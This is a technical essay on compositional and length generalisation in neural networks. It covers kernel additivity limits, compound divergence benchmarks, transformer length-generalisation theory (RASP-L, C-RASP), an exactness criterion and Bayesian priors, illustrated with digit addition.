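Now we change the task to "are both digits in the same half?", with 0 to 4 as one half and 5 to 9 as the other. We code yes as +1 and no as −1. The three training answers are −1 for (7, 0), −1 for (0, 8) and +1 for (0, 0), so the model predicts −1 − 1 − 1 = −3 for (7, 8). The correct answer is +1, and the model is wrong by the same amount on every pair in the held-out block.

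One could object that this test is unfair. No two high digits ever occur together in training, so nothing in the data shows that 7 and 8 belong to the same group instead of to two different ones. But the limit remains if we hold out only (1, 2), (1, 8), (7, 2) and (7, 8) and train on the other 96 pairs. Additivity requires

$$f(1,2)+f(7,8)=f(1,8)+f(7,2)$$

If all four answers had the right sign, the left side would be positive and the right side negative. The model must therefore get at least one answer wrong, even though the 96 pairs contain plenty of evidence about which digits belong together.

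Tasks that look alike can fall on different sides of this limit. "Which digit is larger?" is additive, because the sign of $a-b$ gives the answer. Lippl and Stachenfeld show that a kernel model can infer an unseen ranking from known ones but cannot do the same with group membership. *AutoHebb* (2026) notes that humans and animals can reportedly do both.

### Two ways to fail on a solvable task

A kernel model may still get an additive task wrong, because fitting the data with small weights spreads the fit over all the available features. On training pairs, part of the answer comes from the individual digits and part from the pair itself. When a pair is new, the second part is missing. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

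Its size depends on $S=(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)/(\kappa_2-\kappa_0)$, the fraction of the similarity between identical questions that one shared digit already provides. At $S=0.5$ the two digits account for all of it and nothing leaks. Suppose the training set contains every pair that includes at least one of $p$ particular numbers, and that the average is zero both for these $p$ numbers and for all the numbers in the task. The prediction for an unseen pair is then the true sum times

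$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}$$

This factor is 2/3 when the numbers range from −4 to 4, every training pair contains a zero, and $S=0.4$, so the model outputs 4 when the true sum is 6. Our digits don't average zero, but we can solve the same regression directly. With $S=0.4$ and a freely adjustable constant, the model outputs 14.0 for 7 + 8 and 16.8 for 9 + 9, even though it has the right kind of rule and fits all 75 training pairs exactly.

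Shortcut bias is a different problem, which Lippl and Stachenfeld illustrate with a task that has three components, a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for each category. In the hardest version, training leaves out every case where the first feature's value belongs to category 2 and the second's belongs to category 1. In the remaining cases, the correct answer is category 1 two-thirds of the time in context 1, and category 2 two-thirds of the time in context 2. A model can therefore fit the training data by answering from the context alone and memorising the exceptions, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer on every held-out case. An easier version leaves out only four of the nine held-out feature combinations, so the context predicts only 9/16 of the training answers.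 Most of the kernels they examined generalised correctly in the easier version, but success in the hardest version depended on details such as the network's depth.

### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained ordinary image networks on both tasks, using pictures as the components. They used MNIST digits for convolutional networks and CIFAR-10 photographs for residual networks and vision transformers, and assigned a number or feature value to each class of picture. The training sets had 20,000 to 40,000 examples.

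On addition, the networks' average answers to new pairs rose roughly in a straight line with the true sum, but too slowly, as expected from the leak. The slope improved when more numbers appeared in all their combinations during training, and when the two pictures were further apart, which makes a convolutional network represent them more separately. Whether the new sums required interpolation or extrapolation mostly made no difference.

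On the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance in the easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest one. An additive formula explained more than 95% of the variance in the convolutional networks' answers, though less when the pictures were close together. These networks could have computed something non-additive, so this is good evidence that the theory describes more than kernels. But it doesn't describe the convolutional networks precisely. Their tangent kernels changed substantially during training on addition, and the slopes rose with $S$ but didn't follow the formula.

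Networks whose kernel changes during training can also overcome the additive limit. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained small networks on the grouping task. The networks failed on unseen pairs when their initial weights were large, which keeps the kernel nearly fixed, but succeeded when the initial weights were very small, which let them learn new features. Their hidden units learned identical weights for members of the same group, so in our example such a network would treat 7 and 8 as the same input. A convolutional network given pictures of digits failed when the pictures lay on top of each other and did better the further apart they were.

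### Measuring how new the combinations are

Under the additive theory, every unseen pair is equally new. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, propose a graded measure for whole test sets. They generate data from explicit rules, and call the individual rules atoms and combinations of rules compounds. A good test set should have nearly the same distribution of atoms as the training set but a very different distribution of compounds.

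To compare a training distribution $P$ with a test distribution $Q$, they use the Chernoff coefficient

$$C_\alpha(P\Vert Q)=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. Atom divergence is $1-C_{0.5}$, calculated on the atoms, and compound divergence is $1-C_{0.1}$, calculated on the compounds. The small exponent means that it matters mostly whether a compound occurs in training at all. If a test consists of a single compound that makes up 1% of the training set, the compound divergence is only 0.37, whereas an exponent of 0.5 would give 0.9.

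If digits are the atoms and pairs are the compounds, our held-out block has a compound divergence of 1, because no test pair occurs in training. But the test contains only high digits, so the atom divergence is 0.42, far above the limit of 0.02 that Keysers and colleagues set. Holding out the 20 pairs of neighbouring digits (counting 9 and 0 as neighbours) would be better. Each digit would then be as common in training as in test, so the atom divergence would be 0 and the compound divergence still 1.

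Keysers and colleagues applied the measure to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions about films, people and companies, each with a matching database query. They split the data either at random or to maximise compound divergence, and trained three kinds of network to translate questions into queries. All three scored above 95% on the random split. On the maximum-divergence splits, which had compound divergences of about 0.7, their average accuracy ranged from 14.9% to 18.9%. Over many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length explained 11% to 22%. Compound divergence seems to be the kind of term the dispute needs, since anyone with the data and the rules can compute it without looking at a model's answers.

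### Diversity can reverse the prediction

Compound divergence also rises when material unrelated to the test is added to the training set. If we add unrelated questions until they make up nine-tenths of the training set, each test compound becomes a tenth as frequent there. A divergence of 0.5 then rises to 0.6, although the test combinations are no newer than before.

Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, found that more varied training sentences can help a great deal. They used COGS, a test in which a model translates English sentences into logical formulas. In the training set, phrases such as "a cat on a mat" occur only as objects, and the test uses them as subjects. A small transformer got 1.7% of the test sentences right, even after the researchers added more training sentences of the same kinds. They then added other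 kinds of noun phrase as both subjects and objects, such as phrases with adjectives or relative clauses, along with new verb tenses and two invented constructions. Accuracy rose to 92.4%, although the training set still had no subjects of the tested kind. The new tenses, which add no new kind of noun phrase, made little difference.

In related experiments with SCAN, a language of simple movement commands, Moisio and colleagues found positive correlations of about 0.95 between compound divergence and accuracy. Keysers and colleagues had earlier found a strong negative correlation, and I would not call their result wrong.

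The two results are compatible because Keysers and colleagues split one fixed pool of data in different ways, while Moisio and colleagues changed the pool. This means compound divergence can predict accuracy only when the training sets have a similar variety of structures.

Some researchers consider the COGS test unfair because the training data contain no examples of how to translate a subject of this kind. Moisio and colleagues reply that people easily understand sentences whose subjects have a structure they have never encountered. The data do leave the answer undetermined, just as the 75 training pairs leave 25 cells undetermined. But the rise to 92.4% shows that more varied data can still lead a learner to the intended answer.

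*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that image models lost 27% to 95% of their accuracy on unseen combinations. More data of the same kind did not fix this, but more target classes helped. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026), small transformers stayed at 0% accuracy on unseen compositions in a uniform benchmark and did better in a diverse one. Accuracy on the diverse benchmark also rose with the share of test compositions that had an equivalent in training, so part of the improvement may come from test compositions that describe familiar operations in a new way.

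### Language models on the same splits

Pretrained models do much better on CFQ. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) averaged 95.0% on the maximum-divergence splits with Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code. In their method, the model parses the question, translates a series of simpler questions built from its parts, and then translates the whole question. On a sample of 500 questions from one split, Codex scored 80.8% when it saw only worked examples, 87.2% when it also wrote out intermediate steps, and 94.4% with the full method.

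Fu and Liu trained two small models from 2024, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, on the same splits. Ordinary fine-tuning gave averages of 81.1% and 78.7%. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a complete answer instead of each successive token, raised these to at most 83.9% and 80.8%. When the fine-tuned models got a new combination wrong, they often produced one from training instead. The advantage of reinforcement learning largely disappeared when each model could make several attempts, so it seems mainly to have made correct answers more likely to come first. Both models are much smaller than the systems behind the proofs of 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best models can do.

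The larger problem is that a split of CFQ controls only what a model sees during fine-tuning or in the prompt. *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that the pretraining data may already contain the supposedly new combinations. A score of 95% therefore shows that a model can handle these combinations, but not that they were new to it.

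Xu and colleagues propose a test that needs no unseen combinations. They show a model all 16 examples of a task in which each letter of a four-letter string determines four cells of a grid, and ask it to write a program that generates the grids. A program that treats the letters separately scores close to 100, and one that lists whole examples scores close to 0. OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row but 0.7 when each controlled four scattered cells. Its programs for the scattered cells still almost always generated the correct grids, so the test measures whether a model finds and uses the compositional rule, separately from whether its answers are right.

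### Escaping the additive limit

The additive theorem doesn't apply directly to LLMs, and Lippl and Stachenfeld didn't test any. An LLM learns features during training, and it probably represents 7 as more similar to 8 than to 0, which violates the theorem's assumption about similarity.

An LLM can also write down intermediate results. To decide whether 7 and 8 are in the same half, it can label each digit "high" and then compare the labels. Each label depends on a single digit, so even an additive model could learn that step. The final step only compares two words, and an LLM has seen many pairs of identical words. The theorem limits what a kernel model can do in one pass from the components to the answer, but it doesn't limit a system that can use one answer as input to the next question.

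Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, build this idea into the software around a model, known as a harness. In their preferred harness, a coordinating model writes code that divides a long document into pieces and sends each piece to a fresh copy of a model. They trained the coordinating model by reinforcement learning in one domain, such as finding texts with a similar writing style, and tested it in another that calls for a similar strategy, such as finding analogous mathematics problems. Performance in the new domain rose along with performance in training, while the same model without a harness transferred poorly. The harness also helped with inputs longer than those in training.

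Zhang and colleagues explain this by saying that every call to the model is "locally in-distribution" even when the whole task is new. Howard and his critics could both accept this and still disagree about whether the result is interpolation or a solution to a new task. But Zhang and colleagues use "in-distribution" loosely, for prompts that a model can reasonably respond to. They check the subtasks by measuring whether the model solves them, and if success is what makes a call in-distribution, then no in-distribution call can fail, by definition.

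The two sides can avoid this circle by agreeing on the list of subtasks and measuring the model's accuracy on each before they run the whole task. Suppose a task needs 20 subtask calls, each correct 99% of the time, and any error makes the result wrong. If the errors are independent, the model should succeed about 82% of the time. A much lower score would suggest that the model has trouble combining the subtasks, even though it can do each one separately.

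## Rules that hold beyond the training range

All 25 held-out sums use digits that the model has seen. The sum 12 + 7 includes 12, which the model hasn't seen, and an additive model with one value per digit has no value for 12. A model can answer 12 + 7 only if the function it computes inside the training range continues correctly outside it. As usual, the training data don't determine how the function continues, but the architecture limits the possibilities, sometimes so much that researchers can predict which functions a network will get right outside the training range.

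### Straight lines far from the data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied feedforward networks with ReLU units. Such a network computes a function made of straight pieces. Suppose we start at the origin and move in a direction $v$. For a two-layer network so wide that its tangent kernel stays fixed during training, they prove that

$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\;\to\;\beta_v\,h\qquad\text{as } t\to\infty$$

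where $\beta_v$ is a constant slope for that direction. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training data.

Such a network can't continue a curve. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on $x^2$ between −3 and 3. The slope of $x^2$ at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network continues roughly as $6x-9$. At $x=6$ this gives 27 instead of 36, and at $x=60$ it gives 351 instead of 3,600. GELU units, a smoother type common in transformers, didn't help much. A GELU network returned about 1,100 at $x=200$, where the correct answer is 40,000. These errors are large because the network's output grows too slowly, not because it goes wild as Howard describes. Rocha and colleagues also cite experiments by Kang and others in which networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant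 answer instead.

Addition is easier because $a+b$ is a linear function. Xu and colleagues prove that the same kind of network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. A few well-chosen examples can also be enough. For two numbers, 1 + 0, 0 + 1, −1 + 0 and 0 + (−1) are sufficient in theory.

Our 75 pairs don't meet this condition because they contain no negative numbers. A ReLU network could, for example, compute

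$$f(a,b)=a+b-\max(0,a-9)$$

which is right on all 100 sums of two digits but gives 16 for 12 + 7. Xu and colleagues found much larger errors when the training inputs covered only some directions. The point (12, 7) lies in almost the same direction as the training pair (7, 4), so a trained network may well do better there than on −12 + 7, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Networks can extrapolate some curved functions if their designers build in the right curve. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolated quadratic functions well, but a four-layer one didn't, because repeated squaring produces higher powers. Graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points, can use a similar approach to find shortest routes. The length of the shortest route to a town is the smallest of several sums, one for each neighbouring town. If the network is built to take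 the smallest value, it has to learn only the sums, which are linear. Suitably designed networks predicted well on graphs of sizes they hadn't seen in training, but their designers had to know enough about the problem to choose the design.

### Longer inputs

An LLM processes 12 + 7 as text, so a larger number is usually a longer input. Length generalisation means giving correct answers on inputs longer than any in training. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks to see which architectures generalise this way. They trained on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of 41 to 500.

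The researchers sorted the tasks by the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks formal languages (sets of strings defined by exact rules) by the memory a machine needs to process them. The simplest tasks need only a fixed number of internal states. Harder ones need a stack, where the machine can reach only the top item, or a tape, where it can reach every item. They tested recurrent networks (RNNs), which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state, and gave some of them a stack or a tape. They also tested LSTMs, a more elaborate kind of RNN, and transformers.

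Each score below is the percentage of output symbols an architecture got right on the longer strings, in the best of ten or more runs. Random guessing scores 50%, or 20% for sorting.

| Task | Memory needed | RNN | RNN with stack | RNN with tape | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (is the number of ones even?) | Fixed | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 52 |
| Reversing a string | Stack | 62 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 62 |
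| Writing a string twice | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 58 | 53 |
| Binary addition | Tape | 50 | 53 | 100 | 56 | 54 |
| Sorting | Tape | 28 | 78 | 71 | 99 | 92 |

The hierarchy predicts the results fairly well for the three kinds of RNN, but not for transformers, which failed at parity, one of the simplest tasks, but could sort. Transformers scored above 90% on only two of the 15 tasks. Delétang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the code that marks each symbol's position, because longer strings contain positions whose codes never appeared in training.

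The architectures that failed to generalise still failed with more training data, even when they fitted the training strings perfectly. This is strong evidence that architecture matters, but it doesn't show that a transformer couldn't do these tasks with the right weights. Delétang and colleagues acknowledge that their training procedure may not have found those weights.

### Programs that suit a transformer

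Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, proposed a ranking made for transformers. It uses RASP, a programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one transformer layer. RASP has no loops because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In their restricted version, RASP-L, a program can compare two positions or step to the next one, but it can't halve a position to find the middle of the input.

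They conjecture that a transformer is likely to generalise to longer inputs on a task if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. The second condition is meant to exclude rivals like our function $g$, provided that they take longer to write than the true rule.

Copying a string is predicted to succeed when all its symbols are different and to fail when it has only two distinct symbols. If all the symbols are different, as in "a c d b", a simple program can find the symbol it has just written in the original and write the one that comes after it. After writing c, it finds c in the original and writes d. This fails for "a b a a b", because the original contains three a's that aren't all followed by the same symbol. The program would have to keep track of exact positions, which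 RASP-L doesn't allow.

The results agreed with both predictions. Models trained on strings of up to 40 different symbols copied strings of 50 perfectly, while models trained on strings made from only two symbols failed on longer ones. Parity and ordinary addition also have no simple RASP-L program, and models trained on these tasks did no better than chance on inputs at least five symbols longer than those in training.

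Zhou and colleagues then labelled each digit with its place and had the model give the answer from right to left, so that 54 + 37 became "a5b4 + a3b7" with the answer "b1a9". This makes carrying easy, since the model needs only the digits it has just produced and the next pair. Once the training sums were longer than 40 digits, most models could add 50-digit numbers perfectly, even when a carry ran through the whole sum. Models that used the labels but answered from left to right failed on these long carries until the researchers added more of them to the training data. The arithmetic is the same either way, so a claim that transformers can or can't extend addition to longer numbers is incomplete without the notation.

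One weakness of the conjecture is that failing to find a short program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a more precise language, C-RASP. Its programs count earlier symbols that meet some condition, then add, subtract or compare the counts. For example, a program can decide whether a string has more a's than b's by counting both and comparing the totals. No C-RASP program computes parity, because these operations can't tell whether an arbitrarily large count is even.

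*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* proves that an idealised learner will generalise to longer inputs on any task that has a C-RASP program. The learner sees all inputs up to length $n/2$ and chooses a transformer that fits them perfectly with almost the lowest possible complexity penalty. If a program exists, this penalty stays below a fixed limit however long the inputs get, so the learner can only choose from finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some length. Once the training inputs are long enough to include a mistake by each one, only correct algorithms remain, and the learner is right up to length $n$.

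They also prove that no program can copy arbitrary strings. Suppose the first $N$ symbols of an input are the original and the next $N$ are the copy. A transformer of the required kind can pass only about $C\log N$ bits of information from the first half to the second, for some fixed $C$. A string of 1,000 zeros and ones contains 1,000 bits, while $\log_2 1000$ is only about 10, and this gap grows with $N$, so whatever $C$ is, some strings are too long to copy.

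Huang and colleagues tested the theory on 17 formal languages that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise. They found programs for 13 and proved that the other four had none. After training on lengths up to 50, transformers succeeded on lengths 101 to 150 for exactly those 13. However, the researchers chose settings such as network size partly by looking at performance on lengths between the training and test ranges, so the result shows what well-tuned transformers can do and may not hold for others.

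### Newer results on length

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, found an efficient algorithm for deciding whether a given language has a C-RASP program, provided the language can be recognised with a fixed number of states. This is useful because transformers can perform very differently on similar languages. One language consists of the blocks "ab" and "bbaa" repeated in any order, and another of "ab" and "aabb". Transformers' success on longer strings differed sharply between the two, and earlier theories couldn't explain why.

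However, the theory doesn't specify how long the training strings have to be. In 2025 Chen and others calculated sufficient lengths for one-layer programs and some two-layer ones. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then proved that no general method can calculate them for programs with two or more layers. Such a method could decide whether two programs accept the same strings, by checking all strings up to the calculated length. But a C-RASP program can encode a polynomial equation so that it accepts some string only if the equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for all equations. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, a sufficient length can be calculated, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program.

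The theory is harder to refute than the experiments suggest. If a transformer trained on length 50 fails at length 150 on a task that has a program, the training strings may have been too short. If it succeeds on a task without a program, that doesn't contradict the theorem either, because the theorem guarantees success on some tasks without ruling it out on others. The evidence that the theory predicts well in practice therefore comes from its record in experiments. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) also argues that the existence of a short program may not be enough, because a large, randomly initialised transformer mixes many computations together and training may not easily find the right one.

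Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* that, with a fixed vocabulary, letting a transformer write out its reasoning doesn't extend the guarantee beyond problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. One obstacle is finding the latest value of a variable that has changed several times, so they have the model record changes instead of values. If a variable starts at 0 and the record shows two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, the model can work out by counting them that the variable is now 1, and transformers can extend counting beyond the training range. If the model can also use unlimited labels for places in its working, the guarantee covers any computation. In experiments, both techniques helped small transformers with longer problems and improved the answers of three pretrained LLMs.

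Another option is to change the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports that transformers do better on longer copying, parity and addition problems if they repeat the same layers more times for harder problems.

### The exactness criterion

Rocha and colleagues think that a single principle explains these successes and failures. By their criterion, a system generalises outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses there is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. The parts of the representation, and the operations on them, must correspond to those of the mechanism on every permitted input. The formula $x^2$ meets this criterion, apart from rounding errors, but a series of straight line segments that happens to lie close to the curve does not.

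The criterion applies to the rule a system uses when it answers, not to how it was trained, so an approximate search may find an exact rule. Meeting the criterion isn't sufficient, because the data must also determine the rule. A ReLU network can exactly represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if it was trained on only three of them, it won't produce the other 47.

For systems with several parts, Rocha and colleagues propose that an answer is subject to the limits of every fitted component between the question and the answer. Errors can also grow from step to step. The total error stays at zero if every step is exact, but it can reach about 105 if each of 20 steps adds an error of 0.0001 and can double the error it receives.

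#### The radial chirp

Rocha and colleagues also argue that a model must adopt an exact rule before it can identify which inputs far from its training data it can answer. They tested this with the function $\sin(x^2+y^2)$, which oscillates faster with distance from the origin. The training set was 1,200 points in a quarter-ring between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin, and the test points lay in the same quadrant between 2.2 and 4 units out.

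Let $u=x^2+y^2$, the squared distance from the centre. In training, $u$ runs from 1 to 4.84, and in the test from 4.84 to 16. The sine repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.28, so subtracting 6.28 from $u$ any number of times leaves the sine unchanged. At distance 3, $u$ is 9, and 9 − 6.28 = 2.72 is in the training range. If we know the period, we can therefore get the value at distance 3 from the training data. At distance 3.5, $u$ is 12.25. Subtracting 6.28 once gives 5.97 and subtracting it twice gives −0.31, both outside the training range.

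Test values of $u$ from 7.28 to 11.12 and from 13.57 to 16 reduce to the training range. These intervals cover 6.27 of the 11.16 units in the test range, or 56.2%, and contain 56.3% of the sampled test points. Rocha and colleagues call queries in these intervals "determined" and the rest "novel".

| | Determined (56.3%) | Novel (43.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Error of six networks combined | 4.43 | 4.21 |
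| Disagreement between the networks, relative to their error | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Average distance to the nearest training point | 1.16 | 0.82 |

The true values are between −1 and 1, so answering 0 everywhere would have been much more accurate than the networks. Their disagreement, a common measure of uncertainty, was only about a quarter of their error. A distance score rated the determined queries as more doubtful because they were further from the training data on average. A program that searched formulas found $\sin(x^2+y^2)$ from the training points alone, and its error on the determined queries was about $10^{-16}$.

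The experiment shows that a query can be far from the training data and still be answerable. But the distance score did not mislead people using the networks, because the networks were badly wrong on both groups of queries, and slightly worse on the determined ones. Refusing to answer the determined queries is a mistake only for a system that has the rule.

The 56.3% also depends on the assumption that the wave repeats, which the training data can't support alone because they cover only 0.61 of a period. The period comes from the formula, which the search could find because the sine was on its list of building blocks. When Rocha and colleagues removed the sine, the best remaining formula fitted the training data noticeably worse, which at least gave a warning. Anyone who trusts the formula enough to use its period can also use it to answer the other 43.7%.

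### What could count against the criterion

Rocha and colleagues write that high accuracy on new inputs would not refute their criterion, because the criterion concerns "what is computed, not what is scored". But if a model's success counts as the evidence that it computed the exact rule, the criterion has the same flaw as Howard's phrase.

They list some results that would refute the criterion. One is a system that relies on a fitted approximation but, on new inputs chosen by an adversary, exactly matches a rule that isn't made of straight pieces. Nobody can observe this for a ReLU network and $x^2$, because a finite number of straight pieces can't match a parabola, so in this case the criterion is true only as a matter of geometry.

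If we allow a tolerance, a network can extrapolate well without having learned the right rule. Suppose a ReLU network has learned Ord's hyperbola $\sqrt{x^2+1}$ well up to $x=10$ and continues from there in a straight line with the same slope, about 0.995. It doesn't have the right rule, yet its answers are off by no more than 0.5% for any larger $x$. Someone who needs exact answers will call this a failure, while an engineer may call it excellent extrapolation. They therefore have to agree on how much error they will accept before testing the criterion.

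With a tolerance of 10%, the criterion predicts where the model will fail on $x^2$. The line $6x-9$ is too low by $(x-3)^2$, so it stays within 10% only up to about $x=4.4$. More training points between −3 and 3 can improve the fit there but shouldn't move this limit much. If the range of acceptable answers kept growing with more data or larger networks, this would support the view that scale can replace exactness. Rocha and colleagues accept steady improvement of this kind, on rules the model can't represent, as a refutation.

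*On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (Wei, 2026) describes a model that learned addition from 16-digit numbers and then added million-digit numbers with 100% accuracy. The model applies one small trained network repeatedly at every position and rounds the results to discrete states. Decimal column addition has only 200 possible local cases, because each column combines two digits and a carry of 0 or 1. If the small network gets all 200 right after rounding, the model adds numbers of any length correctly, even if the values before rounding are slightly off.

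Critics could call this a refutation, because every answer depends on a fitted component. Rocha and colleagues could reply that the rounded network is equivalent to the rule of column addition, so it meets the criterion. Both readings seem reasonable, which suggests that the criterion needs a clearer test for when a fitted component counts as exact.

Wei argues that any score below 100% on a task like addition proves that a model hasn't learned the rule. That seems too strong, since people who understand addition still make mistakes, and Delétang and colleagues attribute small drops in accuracy on very long inputs to numerical errors that build up. A perfect score isn't proof either, because 1,000 correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 0.3%.

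Looking inside a model provides evidence that doesn't depend on its score. When Delétang and colleagues examined an RNN trained on parity, its internal states formed four clusters, one for each combination of the result so far and the last symbol. Their RNN with a stack stored its result whenever a bracket opened and retrieved it when the bracket closed, as a programmer would have done. If researchers can find the rule this way before testing a model on longer inputs, they can use the criterion to predict the result.

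### Language models that write programs

A language model doesn't need to contain an exact rule if it can write one as a program and have a computer run it. In Python, the program `a + b` gives the right answer for 12 + 7 and for integers with thousands of digits. A system can meet the exactness criterion this way even if a fitted network found the program, as long as the program produces the answer.

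Some evidence suggests that training a system to write programs, rather than predict answers directly, changes which problems it can solve. Rocha and colleagues cite a comparison on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver must infer a hidden rule from a few coloured grids. One model learned to write a program, and another with the same architecture learned to predict the answer directly. The programs did better on precise calculations and on combining several concepts, while direct prediction did better on vaguer, perceptual patterns.

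But the language model is uninvolved in answering each question only if someone reuses a finished program. If it writes a new program each time, it still has to understand the question and copy the numbers correctly. A 1,000-digit number is a long string with many repeated symbols, and C-RASP theory predicts that transformers won't reliably generalise to longer inputs when copying such strings. The calculation would then be exact but could start from the wrong number. Letting the program read the numbers from a file avoids this problem, though the model must still choose the right program.

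So Howard could be right that a language model's own calculations break down outside its training data, even if the same model with a Python interpreter adds numbers of any length. To test his claim, both sides would have to say whether it covers the model alone or the model with its tools. They would also need to say whether writing down a familiar rule counts as generalisation, since a model that has read thousands of addition programs doesn't have to discover how to add.

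## Bayesian inference: the prior decides what the data leave open

A system can adopt an exact rule that is still the wrong one. "Add the digits" and "add the digits, but never go above 13" are both exact rules, and both are right on all 75 training pairs because the training sums run only from 0 to 13. But they give different answers to 7 + 8. Bayesian inference deals with this by giving every candidate function a probability before the data arrive and then updating those probabilities.

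Let $P(f)$ be the prior probability of a function $f$, and let $S$ be the training set. Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability:

$$P(f\mid S)=\frac{P(S\mid f)\,P(f)}{P(S)}$$

The likelihood $P(S\mid f)$ is how probable the training answers are if $f$ is the true function. $P(S)$ is the same for every function and only makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1. To predict the answer $y$ to a new question $x$, we let the functions vote, each with its posterior probability as its weight:

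$$P(y\mid x,S)=\sum_f P(y\mid x,f)\,P(f\mid S)$$

### Thirteen or fifteen

Suppose we consider only these two rules, and give plain addition a prior probability of 0.9 and the capped sum 0.1. Both fit the training data perfectly, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior probabilities are still 0.9 and 0.1. The answer 15 therefore has a probability of 0.9. Someone who started with the opposite probabilities would give 13 a probability of 0.9, and more training data wouldn't reduce the disagreement, because both rules predict the same answer to every training question. This would be true even if the training answers contained errors. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point for neural networks. If the training answers contain no errors, the functions that fit them can differ in posterior probability only because they differed in prior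 probability.

A cap at 12, by contrast, is wrong on 4 + 9 and 9 + 4, so seeing either pair once rules it out. A set of 100 random training draws includes at least one of these pairs 93% of the time.

The two surviving rules also agree on the 10 of the 25 held-out pairs that have sums of 13 or less. Testing a model on 7 + 8 can therefore show which of the two rules it has learned, but testing it on 5 + 8 can't.

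The answer also depends on how we combine the votes. If the answers are labels, we would pick 15, which has the most votes. If they are numbers and we want to minimise expected squared error, we should answer with the average, 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 13 = 14.8, which neither rule ever gives.

Most people would prefer plain addition because it is simpler. Priors based on program length make this preference exact, but it still comes from us rather than from the data.

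### Gaussian processes

We can't list every function with real-valued outputs, but a Gaussian process gives us a tractable prior over them. It is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. We only have to choose its mean, usually zero, and a kernel $K(x,x')$, which is now the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$.

This is the same kind of kernel as in kernel regression. Let $f(x)=\sum_j w_j\psi_j(x)$ be a weighted sum of features, and draw each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ is then $\sum_j\psi_j(x)\psi_j(x')$, which is how we defined a kernel. If each training label is the function's value plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the posterior density of the weights is proportional to

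$$\exp\Big(-\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_i\big(f(x_i)-y_i\big)^2+\sum_j w_j^2\Big]\Big)$$

The most probable weights minimise $\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)^2+\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$. Kernel regression minimises the same quantity, with the ridge $\lambda$ equal to the noise variance $\sigma^2$. Since a Gaussian peaks at its mean, the Gaussian process's mean prediction equals the kernel regression prediction. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) traces this result to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. It gives the ridge as $\sigma^2/n$ because it averages the squared errors over the $n$ examples instead of summing them.

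The Bayesian version adds a measure of uncertainty. If $k(x)$ lists the similarities between $x$ and the training inputs, the posterior variance of the function at $x$ is

$$K(x,x)-k(x)^\top(\mathbf{K}+\sigma^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}k(x)$$

The labels don't appear in this formula, so for a given kernel and noise level the uncertainty depends only on where the training inputs are. In the earlier example, with training points at −1 and 1 and almost no noise, the Gaussian kernel's prediction has a standard deviation of 0.79 at $x=2$ and 1.00 at $x=4$. The prior standard deviation is also 1, so the data make practically no difference at $x=4$. The linear kernel has almost no uncertainty at either point.

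The kernels for digit addition differ in the same way. For 3 + 4 + 2, the kernel $aa'+bb'+cc'$ predicts 7 with a standard deviation of 2, because the training sums contain no information about the weight of the third addend. The kernel $(a+b+c)(a'+b'+c')$ predicts 9 with no uncertainty. It would make the same prediction, also with no uncertainty, if the true function ignored the third addend and the correct value were 7.

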